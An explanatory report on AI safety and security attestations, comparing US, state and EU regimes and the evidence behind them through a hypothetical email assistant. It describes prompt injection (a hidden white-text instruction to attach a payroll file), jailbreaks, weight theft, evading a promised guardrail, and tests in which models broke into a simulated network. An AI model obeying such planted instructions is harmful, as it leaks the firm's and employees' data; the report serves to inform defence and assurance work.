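# Minimum safety practice attestations for AI systems and the security evidence behind them

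## What is a minimum-practices attestation?

A minimum-practices attestation is a signed statement that an organisation follows a stated minimum set of safety and security practices for an AI system. A supplier might give one to a customer, a developer might file one with a regulator, and an insurer might want one before it covers a firm that uses the system. Whoever acts on the statement is the relying party. The term covers a family of statements rather than a single instrument of that name, and they differ in who signs, how much they cover and what happens if the signatory is found to have lied.

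Relying parties want these attestations because they mostly cannot inspect the practices directly. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the safety and security claims of companies that train the most capable models are accurate. A signature alone does not give outsiders a way to judge those claims, but it ties a specific claim to a named person, which a marketing page does not.

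### The parts of an attestation

The term "attestation" predates the AI industry's interest in it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for testing and certification terms, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements hold. The statement is issued only after people have gathered material, tested or inspected it, reviewed the results, and decided whether the results are good enough. In everyday usage, people also call a signed page an attestation when nobody has done these earlier steps, and it looks the same as a page signed after doing them.

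The attestation should be signed by someone with authority to commit the organisation, because an engineer's sincere opinion does not bind it. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency's form for software suppliers, required the signature of the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company.

An AI product changes constantly, as the supplier swaps the underlying model, rewrites its standing instructions or gives it a new tool, so a statement signed last month may not cover this month's version. One answer is to attest to a way of working rather than to an individual release. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers this for ordinary software. Its *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* calls an account of ongoing processes typically more valuable than an account of one release, partly because some practices,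 such as responding to reported vulnerabilities, only happen after release. This approach works badly for test results, which describe only the version tested, and an AI attestation usually needs to cover both processes and test results.

Each practice has to be described specifically enough that the description could be proved false. "Every account that can change the product's code requires a second login factor" meets this standard because a single counterexample would disprove it, while "We take security seriously" is too vague to disprove.

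An attestation also needs to state when it starts, when it lapses, and whether the signatory must tell anyone if the practices stop in between. In ISO/IEC terminology, surveillance means repeating the checks so that the statement stays valid, and the body that issued a statement can suspend or withdraw it. If an attestation has neither an end date nor a duty to notify, it can go out of date without the buyer knowing.

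Finally, an attestation does not by itself carry a penalty for being false. The ISO/IEC standard states that the assurance a statement conveys is not a contractual or legal guarantee. Any penalty has to come from a contract, a regulator or a law against false statements. Without any of these, the signatory of a false attestation risks only some reputational damage if someone finds out.

### The email assistant

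As a hypothetical example, a supplier sells a firm an email assistant that reads incoming email, looks things up in the firm's files and sends replies. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take actions as well as write text. Its ability to answer any stranger's email using the firm's files makes it both convenient and dangerous.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, in order to make it act against its user or operator. For example, a stranger might send a routine question about an invoice and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the assistant to attach the latest payroll file to its answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An employee who finds a wording that makes the assistant draft a convincing scam email has jailbroken it.

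The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, are another target. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, without the supplier's filters or logs. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, treat weight theft as a serious risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found weight security in 11 of the policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

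To secure an AI system, a supplier starts by writing a threat model, which records what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, what stops them, and what risk remains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends threat modelling to anyone deploying an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises considering how someone could misuse or manipulate the system, or cause it to behave unexpectedly.

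Hardening then changes the system to make it more difficult to attack. This can mean changing the infrastructure, such as removing the assistant's access to the payroll folder, or changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to report instructions inside an email but never follow them. In red teaming, people or programs then attack the system to test these changes. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions.

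Now suppose the firm asks the supplier for an attestation and receives this, with nothing attached:

> 1. This statement covers Email Assistant, version 3.2.
> 2. We have threat-modelled the product, hardened it against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and red-teamed it before release.
> 3. We protect the model weights in line with industry practice.
> 4. Signed for the supplier by its chief technology officer, 1 October 2026.

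Every line of the attestation could be true of a product that gives the payroll file to a stranger who asks for it. The second line lists activities but not their outcomes. A supplier can truthfully say it red-teamed the product even if nine out of ten attacks succeeded, and that it hardened the product if all ten used to succeed. The threat model could be forty pages long or half a page about stolen passwords. The firm cannot tell whether the testers attacked the assistant with its sending permission switched on, as the firm will use it, or in a sandbox where it could only draft.

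The third line may not describe the supplier's own security. Many suppliers rent their model from a frontier developer and never hold the weights, so a supplier that does this is vouching for how another company protects them. The line matters a good deal if the supplier runs its own copy, but "industry practice" could mean almost anything. The firm cannot tell which arrangement its supplier has.

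The four lines also include no end date, no promise to report changes and no stated consequence if any of them is untrue. The supplier may be honest and its product excellent, but the firm cannot distinguish it from a careless supplier, who could sign the same lines without lying.

### Claim, evidence and assurance

Much of the confusion around attestations comes from conflating a claim, the evidence for it, and someone's check of that evidence. "We red-team before release" is a claim. The evidence would be a dated record of the attacks, the version and settings tested, and the result of each attack. Assurance begins when a competent person checks whether the record supports the claim. An attestation's evidence pack consists of the documents and records that come with it or that the signatory makes available.

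Each can exist without the others. A supplier can attach two hundred pages that nobody has read, which is evidence without assurance. Or a buyer can receive a certificate without seeing the evidence the certifier reviewed. The buyer's confidence then depends entirely on the certifier's competence and on the assurance level, which is how much confidence the check was designed to give.

The name for an attestation depends on who makes it. In ISO/IEC terms, a first-party attestation, made by the organisation that provides the product, is called a declaration, or more plainly a self-attestation. Certification is attestation by a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. People sometimes say "self-certification", but the entry *first-party attestation* in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, advises against the term because it invites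 confusion with the work of certification bodies.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external body still counts as first-party if that body acts for the provider and under its control. So if the email assistant's supplier pays a security company to attack the product, and decides what the company may attack and report, the result is still the supplier's own evidence. It may be very good evidence, but it would be wrong to describe the product as "independently tested".

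An audit is different again because it is an activity. The auditor gathers information about something and evaluates objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand, and may find that it does not meet them. Certification is a statement that may follow an audit. HITRUST, a certification organisation, offers a certificate for the security of AI systems that covers 13 threats and up to 44 AI-specific requirements. The number of requirements depends on how the assessor tailors the assessment, so two certificate holders may have met different lists. HITRUST also tells certified organisations that they still need to address privacy, ethics and transparency.

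The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the supplier attacked version 3.2 in September and that 4 of 200 attempts succeeded, but no one can verify that the assistant will withstand new attackers next spring.

### Attestation by hardware

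Computer engineers also use "attestation" in a narrower and much stronger sense. In cryptographic, or remote, attestation, hardware or software proves to a distant party what code a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual three roles. A device, the attester, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and passes the result to the relying party, which decides what to do. Machines do the work here, but the division matches the one between evidence and assurance among people.

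An experiment by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, shows the method's strengths and limits. They considered a developer who advertises a guardrail, a filter that checks what an AI agent reads and writes, but secretly leaves it out. To let users detect this, they ran the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. When the guardrail program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, *m*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. When the agent answers a message *x* with a reply *r*, the program computes a second fingerprint, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The platform signs *m* and *d* together, using a key that the developer cannot access. A user can then compute the expected *m* from the published code,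 compare it with the signed value, and check that *d* matches their conversation.

In the tampering tests, verification failed as intended in all 10 runs where the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, and in all 200 where they altered the signed document or the reply. Responses took about a third longer on average. But the content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a malicious developer can study an open-source guardrail and learn to jailbreak it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

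Similar hardware can support part of a claim about model weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the weights stay protected in the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between them, and the chip releases its session keys only after the attestation checks out. The email assistant's supplier could then replace "in line with industry practice" with something a customer's software can test. That test would not cover a copy of the weights on an engineer's laptop. A chip also cannot attest that a threat model is sound or that anyone answers when a researcher reports a flaw, so for those the relying party still depends on statements signed by people.

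### Why a floor is worth having

The case for requiring only minimum practices is that most attackers need nothing more than a basic security gap, and AI has so far mainly helped them look for such gaps in more systems.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), concerned red-teaming software that attackers now combine with cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's findings that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The speed, cost and persistence of attacks had changed, and a forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years might now be found within minutes.

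Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the weaknesses in question, all of them ordinary: default or leaked credentials, badly configured infrastructure and weak programming interfaces. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that, across attacks of every kind, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. If a few familiar routes account for most incidents, a short list of practices can guard against most of them, and a buyer can reasonably ask every supplier for the same practices.

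It is less clear how long this will hold. The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, the network may have been better defended than many real ones. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne calls Cyber Essentials, the agency's recommended basic controls, a starting point and not the end goal.

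The November finding concerns attackers who use AI against ordinary computer systems, not attacks on an AI system through the text it reads. The eight-point plan the NCSC published with it includes closing off exposed services, fixing misconfigurations and limiting the rate of requests. The email assistant's supplier should do all of that, but none of the eight points deals with what a model does when it finds an instruction in a stranger's email. Minimum practices for AI systems therefore have to include some whose value the NCSC's finding cannot establish.

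## Who requires such attestations, and what evidence do they ask for?

The US government, three US states and the EU have written rules that come close to requiring a minimum-practices attestation for AI, and six AI companies promised something similar at the White House in September 2026. Only one of these regimes, a federal form for software suppliers, has an executive sign a list of specific practices. CISA wrote that form for ordinary software, and federal agencies have been free not to use it since January 2026. The state laws mainly require a developer to write and publish its own safety rules, and penalize it for breaking them or lying about them.

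The regimes can be compared by who signs, what the signer asserts, what evidence the signer must attach or keep, and what consequences the signer faces for a false statement.

### The US software attestation form

In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It allowed agencies to use most new commercial software only if the producer had attested to secure development practices. CISA released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) for these attestations on 11 March 2024. It took the form's practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a longer catalogue of good practice.

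The signatory states that, to the best of their knowledge, the producer consistently does the following:

- It develops and builds the software in secure environments. This means separating those environments, logging and auditing access to them, enforcing multi-factor authentication, limiting risky software inside them, encrypting sensitive data such as credentials, and monitoring for incidents and responding to them.
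- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes to check its own code and components from others.
- It keeps track of where its code and components came from, to the greatest extent feasible.
- It uses automated tools or comparable processes to look for vulnerabilities, both continuously and before each release. It also has a process for dealing with what it finds, and a programme through which outsiders can report flaws.

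Threat modelling is not on the list, and the form does not mention red teaming either. The SSDF includes threat modelling under practice PW.1, but CISA's appendix matching the form's items to SSDF tasks has no task from PW.1. The nearest entry is PW.2.1, a review of the software's design, but the statement the executive signs there describes tools that check for vulnerabilities. A producer could sign truthfully without ever having written down who might attack its product. Lipner, writing as executive director of the software security body SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, said the group's main concern was this kind of gap, as the form covered only a subset of the SSDF.

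The gap is wider for AI products. The form covers code that the producer develops but excludes third-party components, whether open-source or proprietary. If the email assistant's supplier rents its model, the model is arguably a third-party component, so the supplier could attest that it handles its own code carefully without saying anything about how the model responds to a hidden instruction. NIST later published SP 800-218A, a supplement on AI models, but CISA's form does not draw on it.

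The producer normally attaches no evidence. Instead of signing the form, it can attach a report from an outside assessor who is certified under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency. The form thus accepts either one, although a signature makes an executive answerable and a report gives the agency an assessor's findings. An agency could add its own requirements in an addendum, such as a threat model from an AI supplier, but CISA did not make a threat model part of the minimum.

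A producer that could not sign the attestation had to explain more than one that could. It had to identify the practices it could not attest to, document how it reduced the resulting risks, and submit a plan with milestones. A security team would probably learn more from these documents than from a signed form. The agency then needed an extension or waiver from OMB to keep using the software.

CISA warns that a wilfully false statement may violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which makes lying to the federal government a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Companies can also face civil claims under the False Claims Act. Several items on the form would be hard for a prosecutor to disprove because they include phrases such as "good-faith effort" and "to the greatest extent feasible". The attestation does, however, bind the producer for later versions of the product until the producer notifies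 agencies that its practices have changed, which the signatory promises to do.

### What OMB changed in January 2026

On 23 January 2026, OMB director Vought rescinded M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) wrote that the old policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still collect the attestation form but no longer have to.

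Under the memorandum, agency heads remain responsible for the security of software and hardware on their networks. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of both and develop assurance policies that fit their own risks. They may also write contracts that require a producer to supply, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. For cloud platforms, Vought advises that such contracts require a list of the components in the running system.

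Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that, before this change, the Trump administration had already withdrawn a Biden-era directive to write the form into federal procurement rules, and that many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the whole scheme.

CISA estimated that each response to the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather the data but not the work of adopting the practices. Lipner did not find the attestation especially burdensome, and argued that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements and produce records in the process. A small supplier without such a programme might well find it burdensome.

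Vought's argument about compliance is the stronger one, since a form that needs no attachments rewards people for filling in forms. But his memorandum does not replace the form with a requirement for better evidence. An agency buying the email assistant today could demand a threat model and a full record of red teaming, which is more than the form ever required, or it could decide that its risks call for very little evidence.

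### Agencies' own use of AI

OMB sets separate minimum practices for the agencies themselves in Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a remedy or appeal, and consult users and the public.

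Under the memorandum, the agency deploying the system vouches for its own conduct, and no supplier signs anything. The agency must document what it has done and be ready to report to OMB. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice but must give written reasons. If the agency does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, it must stop using the system. The memorandum sets no special penalty for a false record.

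None of the seven practices specifically addresses attackers, so an agency could test whether a system decides benefit claims accurately without testing whether a claimant can hide instructions in a form. The practices also apply only to high-impact systems. An email assistant that decided benefit claims would count as high-impact, but one that answered questions about office opening hours probably would not.

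### The state frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature amended to bring it close to California's text, applies from January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers offer the same systems across the country.

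The laws apply to very few companies. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same thresholds. The three laws almost certainly don't cover the email assistant's supplier, even if they cover the company that trained its model.

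**Published frameworks.** A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In Illinois this duty starts on 1 January 2028. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and checks that they are adequate, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

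**Weight security.** California and Illinois use the same words to require that the framework cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The laws cover theft by insiders as well as outsiders. They require the developer to describe its approach and then follow it, but they do not specify how strong the protection must be or which attackers it must withstand.

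The legal minimum therefore depends partly on what each developer promises in its framework. A company that promises to keep its weights safe from foreign intelligence services takes on a duty that a company promising "appropriate safeguards" does not. The specific promise carries a greater risk of penalties, which gives legal departments a reason to prefer vague wording. Publication gives companies a reason to be specific, because customers, journalists and competitors can see how little a vague framework commits a company to.

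A large developer publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A reader may therefore learn that a test took place and how it came out without seeing the attacks or the records. The developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the public version.

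**False statements.** The Illinois General Assembly followed California in prohibiting materially false or misleading statements on two subjects. No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it implements or complies with its own framework. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

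Illinois defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An assistant that emails one firm's payroll file to a stranger falls far below this threshold. If a frontier developer lied about its model's resistance to attacks that cause such leaks, the rule on catastrophic risk would probably not apply, and a customer would have to rely on its contract or on general law.

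The fines are small for companies of this size. California allows up to $1 million per violation, while Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. If a developer is proven to have lied, the bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives customers and the public no right to sue under it.

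### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois is the first of the three states to require an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond California and New York, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with laws that rely on documents the developer writes itself.

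Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies.

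The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

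The Illinois Act comes closer than the other US regimes to attestation in the ISO/IEC sense, in which the signature follows a review of the evidence. Its weakness is that the required audit covers compliance with the Act's duties on frameworks and transparency, which is not the same as testing the model. If a framework commits the developer to quarterly red teaming but sets no limit on successful attacks, an auditor could find that the developer complied even though most attacks succeeded. A good auditor would probably raise this when assessing internal controls, but the Act sets no pass mark.

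From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the company can be penalized $1,000 a day for false information in it. The statement contains nothing about security, so it is not a safety attestation.

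### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, including adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that do not sign.

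A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to defining a security goal and putting in place protections that meet it. The goal must name the attackers that the protections are meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders, in light of what the model can do. Of all these regimes, the code comes closest to requiring a threat model, because the provider must state whom it is defending against before it claims that its defences are adequate. The protections that the code describes include security reviews and red teaming.

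The company also gives the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally before it releases the model. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, the evaluations it ran and their results, its safety and security measures, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Under the code, the report also includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The American transparency reports instead give summaries to the public. The public sees less in Europe, where the full report goes to the regulator and a firm deciding whether to buy the email assistant would usually have to rely on whatever summary the developer published.

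The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It has had this power since August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

### The White House accord

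On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties, and names no federal agency to supervise it.

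The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they do. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

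The executives promised future action, so the accord is not yet an attestation that any practice is in place. It had no deadlines until members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set some, which the White House announced the same day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

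The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they are due to have the minimum standards that an audit would check. This gap may not matter much if the auditors spend January preparing. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord leaves most questions about evidence open. The National Law Review points out that it does not set technical standards for what an auditor must test, and Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. The commitments do not mention threat models, attack success rates or how long a company must keep its records. Each company decides what its minimum internal standards contain, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop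 standards and best practices.

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all prompt injections and it does, the filter is operating as intended. The signatories also say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the board committee is the only recipient of the auditors' reports named in the accord. If the company behind the email assistant's model met every deadline, the firm using the assistant would know in February that an auditor and a set of minimum standards exist. Unless the company chose to publish more, the firm would not know what the standards require or what the auditor found.

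The signatories accept that turning these steps into law over time may make sense. Bills pending in Congress would go further, and some proposals would have a public body license the auditors.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who signs | What they assert | Evidence attached or kept | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA software form (optional for agencies since January 2026) | Chief executive or authorised employee | The producer follows listed development practices; threat modelling is not among them | None by default; an outside assessment can replace the signature | Possible criminal charge if wilful; civil claims |
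| OMB M-25-21, high-impact AI | No supplier; the agency documents its own practices | The agency tests, assesses, monitors and oversees the system | Impact assessment and other agency records | No special penalty; the agency must stop non-compliant use |
| California SB 53 | No set signatory; the developer publishes | The developer follows its own framework, which covers weight security | Published framework and report summaries; unredacted copies for 5 years | Up to $1 million per violation |
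| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | No set signatory; the developer publishes | Close to California | Close to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | Lead auditor signs the annual audit | The audit found substantial compliance, or material deviations | As in California, plus the audit report for the model's deployment and 5 years after | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
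| EU code of practice | The company signs up to the code | Protections meet a security goal that names the attackers | Model report to the AI Office, with evaluation results and samples | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Company executives | The company will set up controls, audits and board oversight | Unspecified; auditors report to a board committee | None in the accord; general law still applies |

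## What evidence should accompany each claim?

For a buyer who wants more than a signature, the simplest method is to request the records that each claimed practice would produce if people followed it. An engineer who reviews access rights every quarter produces dated lists of accounts, some of them crossed off, and a red team produces a log of its attacks. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022) calls such records artifacts, and defines an artifact as "a piece of evidence".

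It helps to list the evidence each claim needs before anyone asks for it. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) proposes listing the artifacts that would demonstrate each control, so that a reviewer can mark the control as supported, partially supported or unsupported. "Partially supported" will probably be a common mark, since suppliers often have a policy and a few settings to show but no test.

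### What a record can show

Suppose the email assistant's supplier claims that the assistant cannot open a customer's payroll folder. Its evidence could show up to four things:

- **Someone designed the control.** A written policy says that the assistant gets no access to payroll.
- **Someone put it in place.** An export of the live permission settings leaves out the payroll folder.
- **It works under attack.** A test record shows people trying to get payroll data out through the assistant, and how often they succeeded.
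- **It kept working.** Weekly exports of the settings, logs of refused requests and repeat tests cover the months since.

The policy document supports only the design claim, because it would read the same if the engineer had forgotten to change the setting. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) describes a tool built to compare two organisations' written policies with 1,007 NIST security controls. The paper separates what a policy covers from whether the control works, and notes that a team may also follow a good practice that nobody wrote down. A policy can also be poor evidence of design. One of the paper's examples requires periodic access reviews but doesn't specify who does them or how often.

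Auditors already make a similar distinction. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) has auditors separately evaluate how well a control is designed and how well it operates in practice. NIST's *Risk Management Framework* includes checking whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The White House accord has auditors assess only whether controls operate as intended.

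*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) grades the evidence for a claim. A policy assertion is E1, and a feature's design or a configuration that a reviewer can inspect is E2. E3 is a record of the system running, or a completed evaluation with a limited scope. If a supplier describes the format of its logs but provides no log, the evidence stays at E2. E4 is a full validation package, which includes attempts to make the control fail, a statement of what the tests covered, the remaining uncertainty, and repeat tests after changes. The paper also rates the maturity of a control on a separate scale from 0 to 3, where a policy statement alone earns at most 1.

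Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, applied the method to public documentation for four AI features from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Of the 20 ratings, none reached 3, three were 2, eleven were 1, and six were undetermined. The ratings reflect what a reader can establish from public documentation without test records. They do not show that the products are unsafe, because the companies may hold better evidence than they publish.

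In their worked example, which is close to the email assistant, an auditor plants a marker phrase in a user's personal mail, which a meeting assistant should not read, and runs the assistant twelve times. A single leak would be a failure, but twelve clean runs would be inconclusive unless the auditor had fixed the test's coverage in advance and repeated the runs after changes. A log showing that the assistant refused one malicious instruction is good evidence about very little beyond that attempt.

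### The practices in NIST's AI profile

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) is a good source of AI-specific practices. CISA's form does not draw on this supplement, which adapts the SSDF to building a model and integrating it into other software. The supplement mostly recommends actions without naming the record each should produce, but the action usually makes clear what that record should be.

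A dated threat model should accompany a claim about risk modelling. It should include threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, and theft of the weights. Developers should also consider checking that the AI model does not make significant security decisions without a human. A buyer should ask for the threat model's revision history, because Booth and colleagues suggest updating the risk model for later versions, and one unchanged since the first release is probably out of date.

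The profile recommends storing model weights separately from training data, monitoring them continuously and giving as few people and programs access as possible. It allows only indirect access to the weights and recommends that developers consider preventing all human access. Stronger measures include encryption, machines with no network connection, and requiring more than one person to authorise access. The supporting records are the list of accounts that can reach the weights, the access log and the approvals. A buyer would learn more from even the number of accounts than from a claim that access is "in line with industry practice".

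Developers should protect training data from tampering, check it for poisoning before use, and track where it came from. The evidence is an inventory that lists each dataset's source, hash and poisoning check result. Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot always establish a dataset's source and ask them to document those cases, so an accurate inventory will probably have gaps.

**Testing.** The profile lists red teaming and penetration testing among the suitable methods. Under it, developers should document the results, including every issue they discover and the fix they recommend. This leaves a test record and entries in the team's issue tracker. A buyer who sees only the test record can't tell whether anyone dealt with the issues.

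**Vulnerability response.** Developers should monitor inputs and outputs, tell users how to report problems, investigate credible reports and look for root causes. They should also set criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. The supporting evidence is tickets that track problems from report to fix, root-cause analyses, and the written criteria for withdrawing or rolling back a model.

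No single company will hold all of this evidence. Booth and colleagues describe a case in which one organisation produces a model, a second hosts it and others use it. They suggest an agreement on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to it. The email assistant's supplier can produce records about its own instructions, tools and tests. If it rents the model, only the model's developer has the access log for the weights.

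The SP 800-218A profile excludes deployment and operation, which leaves a large gap for a buyer of a running product. For example, it does not cover the log of emails the assistant actually sent. Organisations are also supposed to choose the practices that suit their risks rather than treat the profile as a checklist. The attestation "we follow SP 800-218A" is therefore too vague to disprove unless it lists which practices the supplier chose.

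### Raw records or summaries

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to show auditors where to look for proof, whereas NIST's profile describes what developers should do.

For secure development, the auditor first interviews the people who run it and reads the policies. The auditor then obtains an inventory of every model the company built or modified during the audit period and checks it against training logs and deployment systems. The auditor chooses a sample only after this check, because a company that picks its own sample can show its best-documented models and leave out one that a team rushed to release.

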